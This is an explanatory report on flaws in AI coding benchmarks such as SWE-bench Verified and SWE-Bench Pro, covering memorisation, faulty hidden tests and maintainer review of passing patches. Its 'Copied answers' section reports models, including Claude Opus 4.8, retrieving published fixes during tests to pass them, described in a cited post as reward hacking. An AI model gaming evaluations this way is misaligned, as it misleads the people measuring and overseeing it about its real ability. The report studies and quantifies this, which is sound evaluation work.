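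Memory should matter most on the flawed tasks, because anyone who remembers the name `get_annotation` can pass a test that a better programmer who doesn't remember it would fail. OpenAI says it found evidence that remembering such details helps models on tasks they have seen, though it describes only one case, `edit_only`, in detail.

### Guessing the file from the issue alone

Independent researchers had reported signs of memorisation before OpenAI's audit. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten models an issue's text and the project's name, but no code, and asked which file needed fixing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Excluding issues that mention a file or an import, o3 scored 70 percent on SWE-bench Verified, 63 percent on other SWE-bench tasks and 50 percent on mostly newer issues from the same projects.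 On issues from seven other popular Python projects, such as NumPy and PyTorch, it scored 47 percent.

o3 scored 20 points lower on newer issues from the same twelve projects, which suggests that it had learned the particular Verified tasks as well as the projects. Learning the projects alone should have helped it about as much on the newer issues. But OpenAI's reviewers chose the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which make the right file easier to guess, and this could explain some of the drop.

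Liang and colleagues also showed models the lines just before a repaired passage and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one repaired passage exactly in 31.6 percent of the tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7 percent. Some repairs are only a line long, so a capable programmer could match them by chance. The researchers did not run a comparison on newer tasks to show how often this happens.

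*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) found an even larger gap with two older Claude models. Working from the issue text alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every file changed by the human fix in 65 percent of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but in only 12 percent of tasks from BeetleBox, a similar collection from other projects. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of memory, because a fix that changes several files is harder to locate completely. When the model had to name only one correct file, the gap narrowed to 73 against 43 percent. When it was also given a list of the project's files, it scored 84 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 87 percent on January 2025 tasks from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated benchmark of the same type. The model can look through the files in an ordinary test, so an advantage that disappears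 once it has a file list may add little to its score.

### Estimates of the effect on scores

Another approach is to test the same agents on fresh tasks. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports that the best agents of the time solved more than 60 percent of SWE-bench Verified. On fresh tasks, the best combination of agent and model solved 22.96 percent of those from SWE-bench's own projects and 18.89 percent of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally simpler. Familiarity with SWE-bench's twelve projects may therefore add a few points to an agent's score even on new tasks. The much larger drop from 60 percent is hard to interpret because fresh tasks can be harder or have more faults, and removing faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench had doubled GPT-4o's score.

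*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) avoided this difficulty by keeping the tasks and disguising the code. Its software renames the project's files, functions and classes in everything the model reads, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It then translates the model's commands back to the original names so that the real program still runs. The researchers also reworded the issues, reordered functions within files and rewrote the code near the fault without changing what it does. They ran the original tests to confirm that the altered code still had its bug and otherwise worked.

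| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini model was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which may be why its score fell the most. For the other three models, new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by two points at most. The models also needed many more steps. For the two models analysed in detail, over 80 percent of the additional steps involved navigating the code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 and produced the same patch.

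These losses are the closest available estimate of what familiarity adds, but they don't purely measure memorised solutions. A database query is easier to recognise when the code calls it a query, and an experienced Django programmer would also work more slowly if somebody renamed all of Django. To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) both with and without the disguise. This offers some reassurance, but the evidence is weak. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise had reduced this model's successes by about a quarter. A similar drop here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide.

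None of the four models in the experiment scored above 73 percent, so the results can't be extended to models that score above 90. The newest Claude models may rely more heavily on memory. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which models build whole programs from a specification, measured how much of each model's code matched the public original in runs of 12 tokens (words or symbols). Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each had 24 to 30 tasks on which more than half of the code matched. Eight other models had none. These three Claude models are among the models that scored above 84 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The overlap makes it more plausible that they copied fixes on that benchmark, but doesn't show that they did.

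### The case for the benchmark

SWE-bench's creators compared older and newer issues early on and found little sign of contamination. Researchers who use the benchmark were still relying on that comparison in 2025. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), for instance, cites it to defend its own results. The argument is now much weaker, because it needs issues newer than the model's training data, and SWE-bench Verified's fixed set of tasks, all from 2023 or earlier, has none for current models.

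Anthropic has offered a more recent defence. It had a Claude model estimate the probability that each patch written by Claude Mythos Preview and other models came from memory, based on signs such as copied code and distinctive comments. It then recalculated the scores without the suspicious tasks. The pass rates stayed stable however strict the filter was, according to *Section 6*, an online summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. At a typical setting, the filter removed 8 to 15 percent of the tasks, and Mythos Preview's 13.1-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified shrank by at most 3.5 points.

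This is good evidence that the lead did not come from wholesale copying. Such a filter is less likely to catch a model that has memorized one function name and writes the rest itself, and pylint-4551 requires only one such name.

Other results suggest that much of the improvement was real. Anthropic reported that between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, scores also rose from 77.8 to 87.3 percent on a version of SWE-bench in nine programming languages and from 27.1 to 59.0 percent on a version with images. Those tasks are public too, but the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended, and scores on it rose from 42.3 to 97.6 percent. OpenAI's statement that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflect meaningful gains in real-world software development is correct in the narrow sense that the benchmark can't measure how much better newer models are,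 but too strong if it means that they are no better at coding.

Even gains that don't come from memorised fixes may not carry over to less familiar software, such as a company's private code. Epoch AI considers SWE-bench Verified much more realistic than earlier coding tests, but notes that it mainly measures the ability to fix simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

If researchers knew which 82 tasks OpenAI's engineers had found faulty, they could settle much of the dispute by scoring every model separately on those and on the other 418. The score on the 418 would show how well a model solves sound tasks, and an unusually high score on the 82 would suggest inside knowledge of the tasks or very good guessing. But OpenAI never published its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. He proposes that every published score should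 come with the results of such audits, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI instead recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew that recommendation five months later.

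## Why did its replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, fail within months?

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro from 23 February until 8 July 2026. Scale AI had published it in September 2025 as a harder benchmark with less risk of contamination. But the benchmark kept SWE-bench's grading method, which uses hidden tests written for one particular human fix, and about 30 percent of its public tasks were faulty. Its safeguards also covered only contamination of training data, so models could often find the published fix during the test and copy it.

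### What Scale AI changed

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) objected in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. They excluded fixes of up to ten lines. Their average reference solution changes 107 lines in 4.1 files, and a task might take a professional hours or days. The tasks cover Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript instead of Python alone. They also capped each project at 100 tasks so that none would dominate the way Django does in SWE-bench.

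The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The public set contains 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. Another 858 tasks, from 12 other open-source projects, are private, so that Scale AI can later check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The last 276 come from the private code of 18 startups. Scale AI publishes scores on this commercial set but not the tasks.

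The open-source projects all have "copyleft" licences, such as the GPL. These let anyone use the code, but anyone who distributes software derived from it must release that software on the same terms. Deng and colleagues assumed this would deter companies from training proprietary models on the code. Even if it does, a licence doesn't stop a model from reading public code during a test.

Scale AI also tried to prevent the kind of fault found in pylint-4551, where the hidden tests called a function by a name that the issue never mentioned. People wrote a list of requirements for each task and, where necessary, an "interface" with the names that the tests expect. One task is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. Its requirements specify the function name `stage_from_google_books`, the exact form of a web address, and a warning if a search returns more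 than one book.

The models depended heavily on these additions. Without them, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9 to 8.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7 to 8.2. Some of that loss is natural, since the lists also explain what the new feature should do, but Deng and colleagues attributed it to tests that accept only a narrow set of solutions. The benchmark was therefore sound only if people had found every such detail in the tests and written it down. The grader would reject correct work if they missed one, and writing too much would give away part of the solution.

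### From 23.3 to 80.3 percent

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, according to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on its July audit. Models could already do better than the starting figure, which matches GPT-5's score at a medium reasoning setting with a limit of $2 and 50 steps per task. Removing the cost limit raised GPT-5's score at its high setting from 25.9 to 41.8 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 17.6 to 42.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score without the cost limit, 43.6 percent. Measured from that score, the rise is 37 points instead of 57.

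The final figure is also hard to compare with the first, because developers run the tests themselves with their own harnesses. *SWE-bench Pro*, a results page from the software vendor Morph, lists developers' scores of 80.0 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 89.9 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In Scale AI's standardised runs, the top score in September 2026 was 61.5 percent, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.

The commercial set is better evidence of real progress because its fixes were never public, so models could not memorise them or look them up. The best score on this set rose from 17.8 percent at launch to 51.5 percent in September 2026. Better harnesses and looser limits may explain part of this rise too.

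### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI first ran an automatic filter that read each task's description and tests along with models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in the project's own code, where they could run tests and study neighbouring files. This helped them distinguish details a competent programmer could work out from those nobody could infer. After several such investigations of each task, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken (27.4 percent of the public tasks). Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken (34.1 percent of the public tasks).

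OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests are the narrow tests of OpenAI's earlier audit, which accept only one way of writing the solution.
- Underspecified descriptions omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a programmer could not reasonably infer. OpenAI had called this fault wide tests.
- Misleading descriptions contradict the tests or point towards the wrong behaviour.
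- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.

Low-coverage tests cause false passes, while the other faults mostly cause false fails. One misleading description is for a function that writes out a book's table of contents. The description's example has one space before the first dividing bar, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the example exactly fails.

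Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the true number of faulty tasks could be higher. The filter was probably weakest at finding low-coverage tests, because these let incomplete solutions pass and leave no failure to investigate. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent-assisted review.

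OpenAI had some interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in an index by Artificial Analysis, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that the withdrawal came in the same week as the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. But other reviewers had reached similar conclusions, some of them months earlier.

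### What other audits found

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, an independent reviewer published an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help, and urged people not to switch to it. The most common fault was lenient tests. For example, one task for the forum software NodeBB is to let invited users register without an email address, but both of its tests supply an address, so they never check the new behaviour. The reviewer also found a test that only code with a bug can pass. It belongs to a task for flipt, a program that switches software features on and off. The code must check whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and it passes only if it returns "false", though the correct answer is "true". The project's programmers had made this mistake and later corrected it.

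The sampling probably explains part of the disagreement with OpenAI over which fault is most common. A random sample includes tasks that models routinely pass, where lenient tests go unnoticed. The reviewer may also have objected to small gaps in the tests that OpenAI's engineers would have tolerated.

Datacurve, a startup that builds training data for coding models, examined the verdicts on individual attempts and reported 8 percent false passes and 25 percent false fails. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had an AI judge decide whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat gives slightly different figures, 8.5 and 24 percent, and reports that about a third of all verdicts were wrong. That total is possible only if both percentages are shares of all attempts,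 in which case the errors lowered the average score by roughly 16 points.

The 900 attempts cover only 30 tasks, and a strict test tends to reject every model's correct work in the same way. If verdicts on the same task always agreed, the standard error of the 24 percent figure would be almost 8 points. Datacurve also published the audit to promote its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE, and its web page calls SWE-Bench Pro's tasks "single-file changes", although Deng and colleagues give an average of 4.1 files per task.

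*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used the same panel of AI judges to check SWE-Bench Pro and the older SWE-bench Verified for tests that demand more than the task description states. The judges flagged 35 percent of the public Pro tasks and 23 percent of the Verified tasks. They gave their most serious rating to 16 percent of the Pro tasks and 8 percent of the Verified tasks. The judges do make mistakes, and caught only 57 of the 75 Pro tasks already known to have this fault, but the difference between the benchmarks is large enough to suggest that SWE-Bench Pro was worse in this respect than the benchmark it replaced.

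*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) was the most thorough review, and Da had also co-written the original paper. It repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. More than half of the repairs changed only grading files, for example to stop the grader from running out of memory, so these 480 tasks were not all impossible. In 156 tasks, the tests contradicted the description or required something it left out. In another 34, the tests checked too little or checked incidental details.

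The table compares the estimates. For OpenAI, the third column counts every broken task whose main fault was not low coverage.

| Audit | Basis | Correct work at risk of rejection | Incomplete work at risk of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and researcher | 286 suspect tasks out of 731 | 23% of tasks | 4% of tasks |
| OpenAI, engineers | The same 286 tasks | 25% of tasks | 9% of tasks |
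| Datacurve | 900 attempts at 30 tasks | 24–25% of attempts | 8–8.5% of attempts |
| *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* | All 731 tasks | 35% of tasks | Not measured |
| Dan and colleagues, excluding grader defects | All 731 tasks | 21% of tasks | 5% of tasks |

### Scores above the supposed ceiling

The best scores in mid-2026 were well above 70 percent, the most a model could honestly score if 30 percent of the tasks were impossible. This is partly because some of the faults make a task easier. Of the 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken, about 69 had low test coverage as their main fault, and a good programmer can pass those. The other 180 or so have faults that cause correct work to be rejected, which limits an honest score to 75.4 percent (551 of 731). The counts from the agent-assisted review put that limit at 76.7 percent.

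As on SWE-bench Verified, a model can also pass some of the overly strict tests by guessing well. Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks whose instructions they had repaired. Before the repair, at least one of the model configurations they tried had passed each of nine tasks, and none had passed any of the other 18. A model that passed the same share, a third, of the 180 tasks with overly strict tests by guessing could reach 83.6 percent without cheating.

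A model that copies the published fix avoids the ceiling almost entirely, because the hidden tests were written for exactly that fix, including its unstated names and extra spaces. A score close to 90 percent on the original tasks is therefore hard to explain without retrieved or memorised answers, though a score of 80.3 percent doesn't prove copying.

### Copied answers

Answer retrieval means finding the known solution during the test instead of working it out. Unlike contamination, it does not require the answer to have been in the training data, so a model can do it on a benchmark it has never seen. SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are especially vulnerable because each comes from a bug or feature request that programmers have already dealt with in public.

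In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post for the code-editor company Cursor, Jain measured how common it was. An AI auditor read all 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which had passed, and concluded that the model had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its successes. When Jain blocked access to the sources and reran the benchmark, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, much less than the 63 percent might suggest.

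Both figures can be right if the model often used a published fix it did not need. A score of 87.1 percent is about 637 solved tasks. The model used the published fix in 63 percent of these, or 401, but not in the other 236. If it had needed the fix for all 401, its score without access would have been only 32.3 percent (236 of 731). Instead it solved 534 tasks. Assuming it solved the same 236 again and none of the 94 it had previously failed, it must have solved 298 of the 401 copied tasks by itself, or 74 percent.

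The assumption is a little generous, because a model's results vary from run to run. But even if the model had solved all 94 of its earlier failures on the second attempt, it would still have needed 204 of the copied tasks to reach 534, so at least half of the copying was unnecessary. The 63 percent measures how often the model used the answer, while the fall in the score measures how often it needed to.

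Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern. One leading model had copied reference solutions word for word on 351 tasks it solved. Without access to the published code, it still solved 237 of them (68 percent). The other 114 make up 15.6 percent of the benchmark, close to the 14.1 points that Claude Opus 4.8 lost in Jain's test.

Lack of ability does not explain all of the lost tasks. An overly strict test can require a detail that a model could find in the published fix but could not work out for itself. Sealing off the sources can also remove documentation that a programmer would normally consult. Claude Opus 4.8's sealed score of 73.0 percent is only 2.4 to 3.7 points below the ceilings calculated from OpenAI's counts, so it may have been solving nearly every task it could reasonably be expected to solve.

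The amount of copying depends on the model and on the instructions. Jain found more attempts when the prompt told the model to work without stopping. When the sources were sealed, Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, while Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost the most, falling from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.8's lead over Composer 2.5 grew from 12.4 to 19.0 points, so open access had hidden about a third of the difference between them.

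Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a coding tool, develops a model that competes with others it tested, and runs a private benchmark, CursorBench, which Jain recommends as a safer design. The finding about Composer 2.5 makes the study more credible, since Cursor has little reason to exaggerate its own model's dependence on copied answers.

### The repaired versions

Two teams published cleaned versions of the benchmark in autumn 2026. SWE-Bench Pro Verified blocked access to sites that host code, hid test files from the models and refined 102 tasks flagged by earlier audits and public complaints. After the leaks were closed, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes, according to Dan and colleagues. If the comparison covered all 731 tasks, the model's score fell by 23 percentage points, a larger drop than in Cursor's test of Claude Opus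 4.8.

SWE-Bench Pro V2, the version by Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI, has 642 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking suspected faults. They corrected descriptions but did not change tests to match them, and they usually discarded tasks whose tests were at fault. For each corrected description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution had to solve the task from the new text alone. During a test, the model can connect only to its own provider, and the grader applies the model's patch to a fresh copy of the project.

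One repaired task comes from vuls, a program that checks computers for security weaknesses. Under the instructions, models had to keep application names exactly as found, so they reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". No configuration had passed this task, but all five systems in the comparison passed after the engineers added the missing rule. The old grader had also failed 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 because it could not install its tests when a model had edited one of the same files, even if the edit was correct.

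Claude Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks (99.4 percent) after the answers were sealed off and the faults repaired. Claude Fable 5.1 solved two fewer (99.1 percent). The repaired benchmark was saturated for the strongest models as soon as it appeared, although it still distinguished them from weaker ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 87.2 percent. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards do not prevent memorisation, because the public fixes are older than the models.

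They also selected 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9 to 98.0 percent. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are tied on the other 591 tasks, but GPT-6 Astra solves 46 of the hard ones and Gemini only 30. The top four systems are still too close to rank. The researchers chose these tasks partly because several models had failed them, so those models' low scores are to some extent a result of the selection.

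When OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, it called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, instead of more tasks taken from the history of public projects. It did not name a successor. DeepSWE follows that approach. According to AI Engineer (2026), a developers' conference, it has 113 newly commissioned tasks with no published solution to retrieve. Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding agent index in mid-June. Version 2.1 of that index contains neither benchmark (Artificial Analysis, *Coding Agent Index Methodology*).

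## Is a bug fixed when the tests pass?

A patch that passes SWE-bench's hidden tests has usually changed the behaviour reported in the issue. A project's maintainers, the programmers who decide whether to merge a patch into the official code, also look for damage that the tests miss and for code that others will struggle to read or extend. In a study published in March 2026, maintainers of three SWE-bench projects accepted only about 40 percent of the AI patches that had passed the tests. They also rejected about a third of the human patches they saw, all of which had been merged years earlier.

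### METR's study

METR is a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

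The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 human ones on GitHub, much as they would review any pull request, without knowing who had written each one. For each patch, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave a reason, and estimated how close it was to an acceptable solution. In the main analysis, a patch that failed the hidden tests counted as rejected.

Some of the conditions helped the models. METR deleted leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a project would normally require. The maintainers did not have the project's automatic checks, but they knew the patches had passed a set of tests.

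On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches (32 of 47), so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if the maintainers accepted a model's patches on 34 percent of the tasks, its adjusted rate is 50 percent. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

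The adjustment narrows the gap between the average test score and the maintainers' acceptance rate from 34.9 to 24.2 points. It does this by dividing the acceptance rate by 0.68. For that to add 10.7 points, the unadjusted rate must be about 23 percent, which puts the adjusted rate at about 33 percent and the average test score at about 58 percent. The maintainers therefore accepted about 23 of every 58 patches that passed the tests, or 40 percent. The adjustment raises this share to 58 percent, leaving 42 percent rejected, which METR describes as roughly half.

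### How reliable is the human reference?

Dividing by 0.68 treats the rejection of human patches as due to chance or taste that would affect AI patches just as often. The 68 percent is based on 47 patches and has a standard error of 6.8 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 55 to 81 percent. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at 55 percent and 30 points at 81 percent, which is substantial either way. METR's error margins leave out this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, since these are part of code they work on. That would have made the 68 percent too high and the adjusted gap too wide.

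Reviewers often disagree about patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment by Le and colleagues in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five independent judgements on each. All five agreed on 118 patches (62.4 percent). If all the patches were equally clear-cut, this would mean that each reviewer departed from the common verdict about 9 percent of the time, since 0.91⁵ is about 0.62. METR's maintainers rejected far more than 9 percent of the human patches, probably because they were deciding whether to merge each patch, which leaves more room for taste than deciding whether it is correct.

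The reviewers also estimated how close each patch was to an acceptable solution. On average, they put the human patches 90 percent of the way there, and they rated about 85 percent of those patches at 80 percent or higher. METR then used the 80 percent mark as a more lenient standard for the AI patches. The models' adjusted scores were still only about half of their test scores, so minor unfinished details cannot explain most of the gap.

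The 68 percent measures how maintainers judged finished fixes that had already passed one review, so it is not a human baseline for SWE-bench. The reference solutions can't serve as a baseline either, because they pass the tests by construction. To get a human baseline, researchers would have to give the tasks to programmers who had not seen them and put their first attempts through the same tests and review.

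### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers sorted their objections into three main groups. Some patches did not properly fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own. Others fixed it but broke something else. The rest worked but were badly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 gained little in acceptance over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its attempts failed only on code quality, whereas the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality, although it passed almost as many tests.

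The gap also varied by project. It was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the pytest gap could reflect a strict reviewer as easily as a demanding project.

A rejected patch can still save work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, staff reviewed 15 patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for two large open-source projects. None was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the human programmers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one did not fully work. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each of these four, whereas the original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours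 to do the tasks. Four patches are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. Even if half of the model's passing patches were acceptable, reviewers would reject four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

In both studies, the models had one attempt and received no review comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The 2026 study also used only one harness. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems and does not regard the gap as a basic limit on what the models can do.

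### Did acceptance improve as test scores rose?

METR also expressed the results as a "time horizon", the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Length here means the time a human programmer would need. The table lists the models in order of release.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
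| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual values are rough because SWE-bench Verified gives task lengths only in broad bands, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and several estimates lie outside the range that the data cover well. The difference between the two columns is more reliable than the change within either column.

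In the main analysis, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. With a standard error of 5.5 points, this difference is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. Without GPT-5, which did not have the best score when it came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn alone, acceptance rose faster than the test score. METR therefore calls the evidence for a widening gap weak.

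The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* went further and argued that acceptance had not improved at all for more than a year. It left out one model at a time, fitted a line to the other four and checked how well the line predicted the missing one. A flat line predicted best, with an average squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a line with one upward step and 0.0129 for a steadily rising line.

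These numbers can't support such a strong conclusion. Taking square roots gives typical errors of 11.4 points for the rising line and 10 points for the flat one, a small difference with only five models. With so little data, the method favours simple lines even when there is a real trend. The flat line even beat the single step. That would mean no improvement since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but METR found a large increase between that model and its successor. The five models are also an uneven series, because they come from two developers and mix top models with mid-range ones.

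Entropic Thoughts acknowledges that nobody had measured newer models as carefully. By mid-November 2026, no repeat of the study had appeared in METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter research updates. The models that score above 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified all came out after Claude Sonnet 4.5, so METR's acceptance rates do not apply to them.

### Tests that are too strict or too weak

METR's study seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark. The maintainers in METR's study reviewed 31 failing patches from 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one task (3.7 percent). OpenAI's engineers found faults in 82 of 138 tasks, and most of these faults lead the grader to reject correct work.

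Much of the difference comes from how the samples were chosen. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, which is where faulty tests should be most common. METR took its 31 patches from a pilot and a later check, without selecting for suspicious tests. The questions also differed, since OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether a maintainer would merge a particular patch that had failed. A patch that fails an unfair test can still be unfit to merge for other reasons.

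A rough calculation shows how far the results differ. OpenAI's 82 tasks are 16.4 percent of the benchmark, and the tests rejected about 42 percent of the attempts in METR's sample. If every attempt at those 82 tasks failed, they would account for about 39 percent of the failures, or 10 or 11 of METR's 27 tasks. If maintainers accepted these at the same 40 percent rate as patches that passed the tests, they would have accepted about four. They accepted one, and chance alone would produce a result that low about one time in 15. The true number may well lie between one and four. If it were four, METR's adjusted gap would shrink from 24 to about 15 points.

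According to OpenAI, the tests are strict because they come from pull requests, where programmers write tests to check one specific change rather than to judge every possible solution fairly.

The same tests can also be too weak. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) reports that SWE-ABS, a project that adds stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified, rejected 19.78 percent of the passing patches from the 30 best agents. The paper's own count for all 39 agents in the SWE-ABS data is 2,682 of 14,446 patches, or 18.6 percent. Some of the added tests may themselves be unfair. But if about a fifth of passing patches are wrong, an agent that scores 80 percent has solved only about 64 percent of the tasks, even before considering code quality. SWE-Bench Pro's lenient tests also inflate scores.

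### Merge rates in everyday projects

Records from GitHub look more favourable to AI than METR's experiment. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Projects merged 71 percent of all the pull requests and 64 percent of the bug fixes. Merge rates ranged from 43 percent for GitHub's Copilot to 83 percent for OpenAI's Codex, which wrote almost two thirds of the pull requests. The combined rate for the other four agents was 51 percent.

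These rates come from a different situation, in which people choose which jobs to give an agent and can ask for corrections before the merge. Many projects also have looser standards than scikit-learn or pytest. In *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), projects merged 57 percent of the changes that agents submitted to make software faster, compared with 65 percent of people's. The median time to merge was 2.65 hours for people's changes and 0.03 hours (about two minutes) for agents', which leaves little time for a careful review.

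Merging also depends on things other than the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 analysis of 659,501 pull requests, in which an author's history with the project and connections to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) studied 8,106 fixes involving agents and found that some stayed unmerged because of workflow or timing, while others failed tests or were incomplete. METR avoided much of this outside influence by hiding who wrote each patch and asking for a verdict on it.

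### FrontierCode

Having maintainers review every patch is too slow for routine testing. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to write the maintainers' standards into the grader instead. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers created 150 tasks from 36 projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the model also receives the project's general rules on testing and style.

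Each task has a list of criteria. Some are "blockers", which a patch must meet for the maintainer to merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as readability.

Ordinary tests check whether the patch works and breaks nothing. Several other checks cover what SWE-bench leaves out:

- The grader runs the model's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they must fail. A test that passes there has not detected the bug.
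- It limits which files a patch may touch and how much it may change.
- A language model judges matters of style and design.
- Another AI tool adapts the reference tests to the names and wording in the patch, so that a solution does not fail merely because it calls a function something else.

Adapting the tests would prevent false failures like the one in pylint-4551. But it would also make the grade depend on an AI tool's edits, which could introduce new mistakes.

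One FrontierCode task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to handle every warning in a program that checks data files. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text as with the maintainer's solution, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, the warning would be split between two places. The maintainer had made this a blocker, and the patch scored zero. Another maintainer might have accepted it, since METR's maintainers often rejected code that their own projects had merged.

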